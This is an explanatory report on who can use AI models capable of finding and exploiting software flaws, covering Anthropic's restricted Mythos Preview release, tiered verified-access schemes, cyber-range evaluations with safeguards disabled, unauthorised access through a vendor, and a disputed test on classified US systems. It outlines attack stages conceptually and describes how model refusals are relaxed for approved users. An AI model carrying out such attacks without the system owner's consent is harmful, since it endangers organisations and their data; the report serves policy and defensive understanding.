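# Who has access to AI models that can break into secure computer systems

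## What an AI cyber capability is and what it means to have access to one

Some general-purpose AI models, which also write software and draft reports, can now find flaws in software and, in tests, take over simulated company networks without human help. Who should be able to use them became a practical question in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, judged its hacking skill too dangerous for public release, and gave it to about 50 organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing (Just Security, *Too Dangerous to Deploy*). In June, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told a Senate hearing that the tool had broken into almost all of the US government's classified systems within hours (WGAU, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). By the end of the year, anyone with an account could use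 some versions of such models, while others were available only to vetted security teams.

An AI cyber capability is a model's ability to use knowledge of computer security to pursue a goal, such as finding a flaw in a program or getting into a network. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, have the strongest cyber capabilities. They work as agents, which means they run a command, read the output, and choose the next command, repeating this for hours if necessary.

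### The steps of an attack

Harrow Freight, an invented company, has a website where customers upload shipping documents. A program on the web server converts each document into a standard format, and it accepts the file size stated in the document without checking it. This missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. It is also a zero-day if the people who could fix it, here Harrow and the program's maker, don't yet know about it. An AI model looks for such flaws much as a person does, by reading code, guessing where a flaw might be, giving the program unusual input and studying any crash that results.

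To turn a crash into a break-in, the attacker still needs an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability to do something the system's owner did not allow. Here it would be a document that makes Harrow's server run a command the attacker has chosen. Writing an exploit is usually harder than finding the vulnerability. Historically, attackers have exploited only 5 to 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security. It argues that Mythos is new less because it finds flaws than because it exploits them unaided, potentially within minutes or hours of discovery.

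A working exploit may give an attacker only limited access. Harrow's conversion program can read uploaded documents and do little else, so the attacker chains the first vulnerability with a second one in the server's operating system to gain administrator rights. The attacker then moves through the network, using the nightly backup password stored on the server to log in to the backup machine, which holds the payroll and every customer's records.

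Real attacks involve dozens of such steps and take human experts hours, days or weeks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute, a UK government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attackers or defenders. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. A model that does well on individual skills can still fail to complete a full attack. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that test a single skill, but it finished the range in only 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

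Definitions of a dangerous capability differ in how much of an attack they require a model to carry out. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find zero-days in many hardened real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. A model could meet the first condition without ever having moved through a network.

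### Why the same skills serve defence

Harrow's own security staff would want to do everything described above. Once they find the flaw, they can report it to the program's maker. They can use the exploit to prove that the flaw is serious and, once a patch arrives, to test whether the patch works. By chaining flaws, they can discover that two that look minor on their own together allow a takeover, and by moving through the network, they can find the stored password. Companies pay outside specialists to do this work, which is called penetration testing.

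AI cyber capabilities are dual-use. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that vulnerability discovery is useful to software developers, but malicious actors can use the same findings to attack faster and on a larger scale. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says AI could speed up defenders' work in hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response to them. A developer would struggle to remove a model's offensive skills without weakening its defensive ones, because much of the work requires the same skills. Offensive and defensive uses differ in whether the system's owner has agreed, which the text of a request rarely proves.

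Attackers benefit sooner than defenders, though, because they can use an exploit as soon as it works. Defenders have to write a patch and then get it onto every affected machine. According to Just Security, patches are usually installed weeks to months after their release.

### What protects a classified system

A classified system is a government computer system that holds secret information, usually on a network kept apart from the internet. Suppose a defence ministry uses the same document-conversion program as Harrow, on a classified network, to plan its own shipments. The program has the same flaw there. But because the network is separate, a stranger cannot upload a document to it from abroad, steer a break-in step by step, or copy the shipping plans out over the internet. The separation may also slow the repair, since staff have to carry patches onto the network.

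Besides a capable model, an attacker needs a route into the system, such as an infected memory stick, a supplier whose updates the ministry trusts, an insider, or a forgotten connection. The attacker also needs to know how the system works. Anyone can study a commercial program at home, but software that the ministry wrote for itself is harder for outsiders to study. The work takes time, and the attacker must go unnoticed throughout.

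Tests of AI models tend to supply some of this in advance. The AI Security Institute explains that the attack chains in its ranges begin once the attacker has access to the network. The ranges used for Mythos Preview also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Of the items on the list, a strong model reduces time the most. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the institute's hardest range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. That run also had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An owner testing a classified network can give the model access, but a foreign intelligence service has to create its own way in.

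### Five levels of access

"Access" to a model can mean anything from receiving one repaired line of code to owning a copy of the whole thing.

At the lowest level of access, a user receives only a finished result. Harrow might buy a scanning product that runs a powerful model in the background and returns a list of suggested patches, but Harrow's staff could not type their own requests. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour comes when users have direct access to the model, and that the risk is much lower when they can receive only a patch or an alert. That seems right, but a patch shows where the flaw was, and a skilled reader can work backwards from it to attack machines that have not yet installed it. The developer and the security firms that build the products jointly control this level of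 access. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to customers.

The next kind of access is to the public model with safeguards. Trained refusals, automatic filters and account monitoring stop the model from helping with harmful work. Anyone with an account can use it, and the developer alone decides what the filters block. Harrow's programmers could have it review their code or sort security alerts, but it would probably decline to write the exploit.

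A user who wants the exploit can apply for reduced refusals, a setting for approved users in which a model carries out security work that it would otherwise decline. Users apply through a verified access programme, in which a developer checks who they are and then grants stronger cyber capabilities. The developer again decides whom to approve, and OpenAI warns customers that a purchase or contract does not guarantee approval. Anthropic, however, reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government, and inside an approved company an administrator usually picks which employees get the setting.

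The next level up is the specialised cyber model, a separate version trained for security work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares it with the levels below, using a request for an exploit of a published vulnerability. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered a scanner for affected versions. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber would do both. OpenAI had trained this first cyber model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August. OpenAI decides which organisations may use these models. Anthropic's programme has no separate cyber model and instead adjusts the safeguards on its general ones.

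The last level is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself, unless someone steals them. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and after that nobody controls access. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who run a model on their own hardware can retrain it without restriction, and that outsiders have little or no ability to monitor them. If Harrow's attacker has the weights, the attacker can remove the model's safeguards by retraining it.

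### Choosing who gets what

Differential access is the policy of giving defenders a capability earlier, or in a stronger form, than everyone else. The 2025 report *Asymmetry by Design* gives a procedure for this, mainly for AI developers, with three approaches, the stricter ones meant for more dangerous models.

- **Promote Access** suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens the model widely, perhaps with published weights, and pushes defenders to adopt it through early access or financial incentives.
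- **Manage Access** sorts users into tiers. The most trusted get a model with minimal safeguards, a second group gets reduced ones, and everybody else gets the ordinary public version.
- **Deny by Default** limits a capability to a few selected defenders. The report reserves it for extreme cases, such as a model that would give poorly resourced hackers the powers of a state. At its strictest, only the developer and governments would have access.

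Three criteria decide between them. The first is how capable the model is, on a scale borrowed from the AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's level is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is at level 5. Safeguards can lower the effective level, so a very capable model might still be released to the public.

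The report's second criterion is the defenders' maturity (whether they can keep the tool secure and put it to use) and criticality (how much depends on them). If thousands of companies run the document-conversion program and its maker has a competent security team, the maker would be among the first to get access. A water utility with no security staff is critical but immature, so it also gets priority, along with help using what it receives. An independent researcher who finds flaws in widely used software comes next. Harrow, on whom few others depend, would have to wait for the patch. The third criterion is the developer's goal. A narrow goal, such as fixing flaws in widely used open-source software, considerably shortens the list of candidates.

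The report uses capability as an admittedly imperfect stand-in for risk, because actual harm also depends on costs, each side's resources and how quickly each adopts the tool, all of which are hard to model. It also recognises that restricting a model has risks. Attackers may steal the model, build their own, or use an open-weight model just behind the frontier, and defenders who have had nothing to practise with will then be unprepared, a situation the report calls an "offensive overhang". Once open models match a restricted one, the report suggests, the developer may do better to promote its own model. The right approach to a given model can therefore change as other models improve.

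### Whether a capability exists, who may use it and who can

GPT-6.2 Astra shows how easy it is to confuse a model having a cyber capability with the public having access to it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) establishes that the capability exists, since the model took over the hardened network in every completed run. But the institute had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results do not reflect how the model performs in public use.

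OpenAI sets the rules on who may use that capability. As of late November 2026, it applied standard safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra for everyone outside the upper tier of its verified access programme, and individuals could not apply for that tier.

People who have permission to use a model may still be unable to use it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish a model's availability from its accessibility, which depends on resources, technical usability, and whether the model suits the user's purpose. Anyone could download the open weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, but at early 2025 prices the processors to run it cost at least $200,000, not including servers. Renting was cheaper, and small models derived from larger ones could run on a personal computer. Expertise can also be lacking. A water utility may be approved to use a powerful model but have no staff who know what to ask it.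 Conversely, some people gain access without permission. Just Security notes that within weeks of the launch of Mythos Preview, at least one group that Anthropic had never approved was using it through one of the company's vendors.

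## Project Glasswing and the first restricted release

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it ruled out a public release. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model as a general-purpose one whose hacking ability comes from its skill at coding and reasoning. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic's staff had used it to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering.

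Anthropic described three cases in which patches already existed. OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. FFmpeg, a component that many programs use to play and convert video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model found several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and combined them to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

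Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities than about its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites the model's ability to build complete attack chains as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. Anthropic also had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and planned to develop them first on a less dangerous model. It expected other developers to build similar models before long, so it wanted the owners of critical software to start fixing vulnerabilities early.

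Outside testers confirmed much of this. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mythos Preview outperformed its predecessors in the AI Security Institute's April tests, but Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that it could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself.

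### The first members and their terms

Anthropic named eleven outside partners at launch. Seven were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. This restricted release came close to "Deny by Default", the strictest approach in *Asymmetry by Design*.

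Members could scan their own code and open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic expected them to look for vulnerabilities, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

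US government agencies had a harder time getting access because their own government had banned Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its software without conditions. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, and President Trump told the government to stop using its technology, according to AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic challenged the measures in court. When agencies asked in April whether they could use Mythos, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, said it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

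Some agencies did get Mythos that month. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* lists the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, among the roughly 50 organisations with access. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose head had declared Anthropic a risk. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported on 1 May that agencies had begun testing Mythos alongside other companies' cyber models. Anthropic's launch announcement mentioned discussions with US officials but named no agency as a user, so the evidence for the NSA's access comes from press reports.

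### Unauthorised use through a vendor

On 21 April Bloomberg News reported that a handful of people outside the programme, all users of a private online forum, had gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the programme's first day, and had used it regularly since. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, and the group was apparently not using the model for cybersecurity.

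Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one vendor's environment. The Next Web adds that the company had no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. On this account, the group could send requests to the model, but nothing in the reports suggests that it obtained the model weights.

Anthropic could vet its members, but it depended on vendors and their staff to keep everyone else out. The Next Web reports that a contractor's employee appeared to have helped the group. Fifty organisations can easily have thousands of employees and suppliers, any of whom might pass on access deliberately or carelessly. Fortune (2026) reports that the speed of the leak did not surprise David Lindner, a security chief. It also reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks after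 the launch.

It is hard to say how common such leaks are. This one became public because someone spoke to a journalist, which a foreign intelligence service would have had strong reason to avoid. The group was apparently not interested in hacking, which made the outcome milder than it might have been but was not a result of Anthropic's controls.

### White House opposition and the June expansion

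About a week after the leak became public, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add some 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to around 120. An administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg that night, 29 April. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, by Lowenkron and Anderson, quotes the official anonymously as saying that members of the administration had told Anthropic they disagreed with the plan.

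The evidence for their reasons is weaker because it comes mainly from the *Journal*'s unnamed sources. According to AFP's summary of the story, officials had security concerns about the expansion and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without hindering the government's own use of Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional members with the government.

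Better vetting could address concerns about misuse or leaks, but not a shortage of computing power. If computing power was the problem, the government was protecting its own access to Mythos, and a power company waiting for the model was competing with the NSA for capacity.

The expansion went ahead on a larger scale five weeks later. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. The company said this followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The reference to the government suggests that the administration had dropped or softened its objection, but Anthropic did not say in the announcement that the White House had approved the list.

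The new members came from more than 15 countries and from sectors that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. This was a sensible condition after April, but it could not guarantee how every supplier would behave.

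Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new groups. The *Financial Times* reported that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Citing one person familiar with the matter, the newspaper also listed countries friendly to the United States, including France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

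### What the programme found

Published figures for Glasswing's results range from 217 to more than 100,000. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) gives the highest figure, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security firm, gives the lowest. Most of the others come from a public dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks its own scans of open-source software.

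| Figure | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Software covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 22 May | High- or critical-severity vulnerabilities found in about a month | Members' own |
| More than 100,000 | 6 October | Vulnerabilities that Glasswing helped uncover | The programme as a whole |
| 37,966 | 2 November | Candidates, meaning every crash or suspected flaw before any check | Open-source projects scanned by Anthropic |
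| 6,009 | 2 November | Candidates confirmed by outside security firms, out of 6,376 reviewed | The same projects |
| 5,087 | 2 November | Findings reported to maintainers | The same projects |
| 629 | 2 November | Reported findings that maintainers have patched, as far as Anthropic knows | The same projects |
| 217 | 2 November | Entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | The same projects |

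The first two figures mostly describe work that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May says that most members had each found hundreds of serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Several members told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Members don't have to publish what they find, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the bugs companies like Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch in their own products never appear in Anthropic's public records.

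Most of the 100,000 must also be outside those records. Two days after Reuters published its figure, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported just over 29,000 candidates from the company's own scans. The 100,000 therefore cannot be the denominator for the share of Glasswing's vulnerabilities that the open-source maintainers have fixed.

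A count of serious vulnerabilities depends on who judges their severity. By May, outside firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged about 91% to be real vulnerabilities, but only 62% to be high or critical. Project maintainers were stricter. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%. If members relied on similar ratings for their own code, the figure of 10,000 is probably too high as a count of serious flaws, though many of the other findings would still be real vulnerabilities.

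### The ledger and the missing fixes

Anthropic's ledger lets outsiders check its open-source findings without revealing the flaws too early. For each flaw, the company publishes a hash, a code computed from a description of the flaw. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. The affected project's name and the type of flaw stay hidden until the disclosure window closes. By industry convention, that is 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner.

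Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind both reviews, examined the ledger as it stood on 2 November. Of its 7,349 entries, 217 were marked as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, while 193 had yet to reach a maintainer and 2,073 were duplicates or withdrawn (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings on the dashboard, a rate of about 0.6%, and calls the result "a staggering failure". The comparison is unfair to Anthropic because the 37,966 are unchecked candidates, and maintainers cannot act on reports they have not received.

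The ledger's count of 217 fixes may also be too low. Its fixed and reported entries total 5,083, close to the dashboard's 5,087 reports, but the dashboard shows 629 patches, nearly three times as many as the ledger. Garrity noticed the same mismatch in September, when the figures were 421 and 202, and suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the terms but doesn't explain the gap.

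One possible explanation is that the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only once its details are public. In September Garrity could match all 202 fixed entries to named projects, and the ledger names a project only after the disclosure window has closed. If so, a recent patch would count on the dashboard straight away but in the ledger weeks later. This would also help explain why the ledger gained only 15 fixes between Garrity's two reviews while the dashboard gained 208.

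VulnCheck also misreads the ledger's duplicates, which Anthropic defines as bugs that match another of its own findings. VulnCheck attributes their growth, from 2 to 1,670 by its count, to Anthropic withholding findings until someone else discovered them. Delay is still a real problem, since Garrity found 18 cases in September in which a project had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

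Even by the dashboard's figures, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had seen the problem by May, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs it had reported. It was still early in the disclosure window, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes, but it also conceded that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

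Checking the findings is slow too. In October Anthropic said people had been able to review only about 6,000 of its candidate findings. It responded by offering a scanning service that projects can opt into, in which maintainers do more of the sorting themselves. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone directly to maintainers without an outside firm's check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all the findings.

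Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had gone through by early November, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had not decided on nine. VulnCheck contrasts this with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real. But that percentage covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that a maintainer will not fix. A maintainer who receives unchecked reports should expect a much smaller share of them to be real, though curl is only one project.

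VulnCheck's argument that the danger was exaggerated is weaker. The firm attributes 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knows of attackers exploiting only two of them. But Anthropic was trying to get these flaws repaired before anyone exploited them. The number exploited would be low if that effort worked, but also if the flaws had never been much use to attackers, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

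### A private company choosing the defenders

Under Glasswing, Anthropic decided which other companies could use a tool that mattered to the security of banks, hospitals and governments. Some of its choices had commercial consequences, because members such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and competitors outside the programme had to use a weaker model. The Decoder reports that Amazon, Google and Broadcom, all launch partners, had recently made deals to supply Anthropic with computing power. This does not show favouritism, since any list of the companies whose software matters most would include several of the same names. But because most members were unnamed, outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had applied its criteria evenly.

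According to AFP, others had accused Anthropic of overhyping a technology it sells while competing closely with OpenAI. Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was mainly a marketing campaign. Hegseth objected to the company's power, telling Congress on 30 April that Anthropic's chief executive "shouldn't have a sole decision-making over what we do". He was speaking during the dispute over military use, but the complaint also applies to Glasswing. Anthropic itself suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from the public and private sectors, might be the best long-term home for such work.

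Anthropic defended the restriction by arguing that the most important defenders needed a head start. In the May update it argued that Glasswing gave them an "asymmetric advantage", while a public release without adequate safeguards would have made it far cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. It did not want to keep the group small permanently, and by June it was saying that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

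The head start was worth more to organisations that could make repairs quickly. Mozilla could fix Firefox as soon as it found the flaws, but volunteer maintainers could not work through thousands of reports at that speed, and giving Mythos to more people would mainly have added to their backlog. The restriction therefore hurt open-source projects less than it hurt companies outside the programme that had the staff to repair their own code. Public models were still useful to those companies. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers, they used it with the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

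A head start also creates a list of known, unrepaired flaws. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings by November, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers through that process. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had not yet reported many confirmed bugs because it lacked the capacity. Until maintainers can fix those bugs, the programme's safety depends partly on how well Anthropic and the firms guard the list.

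Anthropic replaced the arrangement on 6 October, when it announced an expanded programme that other security teams could apply to join. Glasswing's members would move into one of its tiers.

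## The test of Mythos on classified US systems

US intelligence agencies used Mythos to test some of the government's classified systems. Almost everything publicly known about the test comes from one sentence by a senator and later corrections by anonymous officials.

### Warner's remark and how it spread

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He said his source was the head of the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in computer networks. General Joshua Rudd leads both.

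Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, a post in a personal newsletter, gives a longer version of Warner's remark. He says "thank God it was Anthropic" and warns against relying on voluntary testing when a less ethical chief executive might be in charge. He was using the break-ins as an example to argue that the law should require tests of frontier models before release.

Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him, and the published versions of his remark omit the test's date and method. The witnesses probably couldn't have corrected him. A letter to the chairman three days earlier, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), included complaints that the hearing would lack key witnesses and that senators needed to hear from Trump administration officials.

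The remark drew little attention until *The Economist* quoted it on 14 June and it spread on social media about a week later. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, social media users left out the context and claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach, which it had not. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, replied that the quote should not be read literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

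Joshi was guessing about those conditions, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* reported them as facts. It also dated the test to 11 June, the day of the hearing. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* noted that no agency had confirmed the claim. It suggested that, if the claim was true, a commercial model had taken over heavily protected systems autonomously, but Warner hadn't said that the model worked alone.

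### The officials' corrections

Joshi later posted an update, summarised in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), saying a US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd. The official said the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. According to a copy of the update on the forum Hacker News, Rudd did say "hours, not weeks". If the copy is accurate, the dispute is only about what Mythos achieved in that time.

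On 23 June a US official gave the Associated Press a fuller account, which WGAU carried. The official said Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on the tests through Project Glasswing, and Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

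Joshi's source corrected the viral story of a hostile breach, a claim Warner had never made. The AP's source cast doubt on what Warner did say, because identifying "certain vulnerabilities" is much less than breaking into almost all classified systems. Both sources were anonymous US officials and may have been the same person, so the second report may not independently confirm the first.

The official who spoke to the AP also did not deny that Mythos had exploited any of the flaws. The model may have found the flaws without exploiting them, exploited some of them days later, or exploited them within hours. In the last case, Warner was right and the official was being careful. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that the official never said it did.

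The AP's version is the better guide to what happened, though a single unnamed source is weak evidence. It is more specific, and the distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it could easily get lost when a general briefs a senator, who later summarises the briefing aloud. Both sides also had reasons to slant their accounts. Warner wanted mandatory testing, and a dramatic example helped his case, while a government official would hardly want to advertise that the country's most secret systems were easy to enter.

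### Identifying and exploiting flaws in a classified system

The defence ministry from the earlier example plans its shipments on a classified network, using the same faulty document-conversion program as Harrow Freight. A model running on that network could find the flaw without attacking anything. It might match the program's version number against a public list of known flaws, or read the code and notice the missing check. If the ministry is slow to install patches, the model could list many vulnerabilities across most of its systems in a few hours.

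Many entries on such a list would be useless to an attacker. The ministry may have switched off the faulty function, or only administrators may be able to reach it. To exploit the flaw, the model has to build a document that works against the ministry's particular set-up without crashing the server. The model then has to get from the conversion program to the shipping plans, which may sit on another machine behind another login.

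Testers may choose not to exploit the flaws they find, because a failed exploit can crash a machine, and a machine on a live classified network may be supporting a military operation. If the agencies told Mythos to stop once it had found the flaws, the lack of confirmed exploitation is weak evidence of the model's limits.

Other evidence makes fast exploitation plausible. Three days before the hearing, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported on Anthropic research in which Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. However, the researchers used flaws in Firefox, whose code anyone can read and which testers can crash as often as they need to. Testers can't do either with software that a ministry wrote for itself unless the ministry gives them a copy.

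Warner's version is harder to reconcile with the UK's April results, in which Mythos Preview usually failed to finish the AI Security Institute's practice network, even with nobody defending it. A model with that record would be unlikely to take over almost all of a government's classified systems by itself in hours. Either the systems were easier to enter than the word "classified" suggests, or people helped, or "broke into" meant less than a full takeover.

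### The undisclosed conditions

The testing reportedly ran through Glasswing, so it probably took place between the programme's launch on 7 April and the hearing on 11 June, and most likely used Mythos Preview. The agencies and Anthropic have not published the test conditions needed to interpret the result.

It is unclear whether Mythos attacked live systems or replicas. Testers can let a model try anything on a replica, but the value of the result depends on how closely the replica matches the original. It may lack some of the original's barriers or the staff who would notice an intruder. Success against live systems would show that the flaws existed in machines holding real secrets. Virtual Uncle states that the NSA used replicas but gives no source. Joshi's source spoke of internal networks, which could mean either.

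It also matters whether the testers gave Mythos source code. If Mythos could read the code of programs that the agencies had written for themselves, a foreign intelligence service would have to steal that code before it could repeat the work. If Mythos had only what an ordinary user of the systems sees, an attacker who could reach the systems would not need the code.

The question matters much less for common software, and the NSA's classified network runs some. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the network had outages in November, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked to patching work on PHP. Anyone can download and study PHP, a programming language used for many websites.

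The outage also shows how much a repair can disrupt an agency's work. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) describes the agency staggering its employees' arrivals and then closing its headquarters campus to most of them. It was unclear whether a person or an AI had found the flaw, and the reports do not connect it to the Mythos test. But an agency that risks days of disruption whenever it patches has a reason to delay patches, which gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws.

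Where Mythos started probably matters most in interpreting the result. If it started on the internet and reached classified files, the separation that protects classified networks failed. If the testers gave it an ordinary employee's account inside the network, they measured how far an intruder could get after the hardest part, getting in. If they gave it an administrator's account, even a quick success would mean little.

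The evidence suggests that Mythos started the test from inside the target networks. Joshi's source described a test of internal networks, and The Next Web reports that the NSA had authorisation to use Mythos on classified networks. A model also cannot direct an attack on a network it has no connection to, so if the test was on an isolated network, live or copied, somebody had to install Mythos there or open a link to it.

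The amount of human help is just as unclear. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. According to Tom's Hardware, they were adapting Mythos for specific operations. Whether they took part in the test is not public. If experts picked the targets, set up the tools and helped the model when it got stuck, the result reflects the work of a skilled team with a powerful assistant, and a buyer of the model alone would not get the same performance. The result would be much more alarming if the model needed only a single instruction.

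The phrase "almost all" is also unclear, because Warner did not say how many systems the testers tried, or whether "our" meant the NSA's systems or the whole government's, though several headline writers took it to mean the NSA's. A "system" might be a large network or a single application. Suppose the ministry has ten applications that share one login server. If Mythos found one flaw in that server, it might get into all ten, and an official could truthfully report that it had broken into every system it tried. The official could report the same thing if the ten had separate defences and Mythos got past each of them, which would be much harder.

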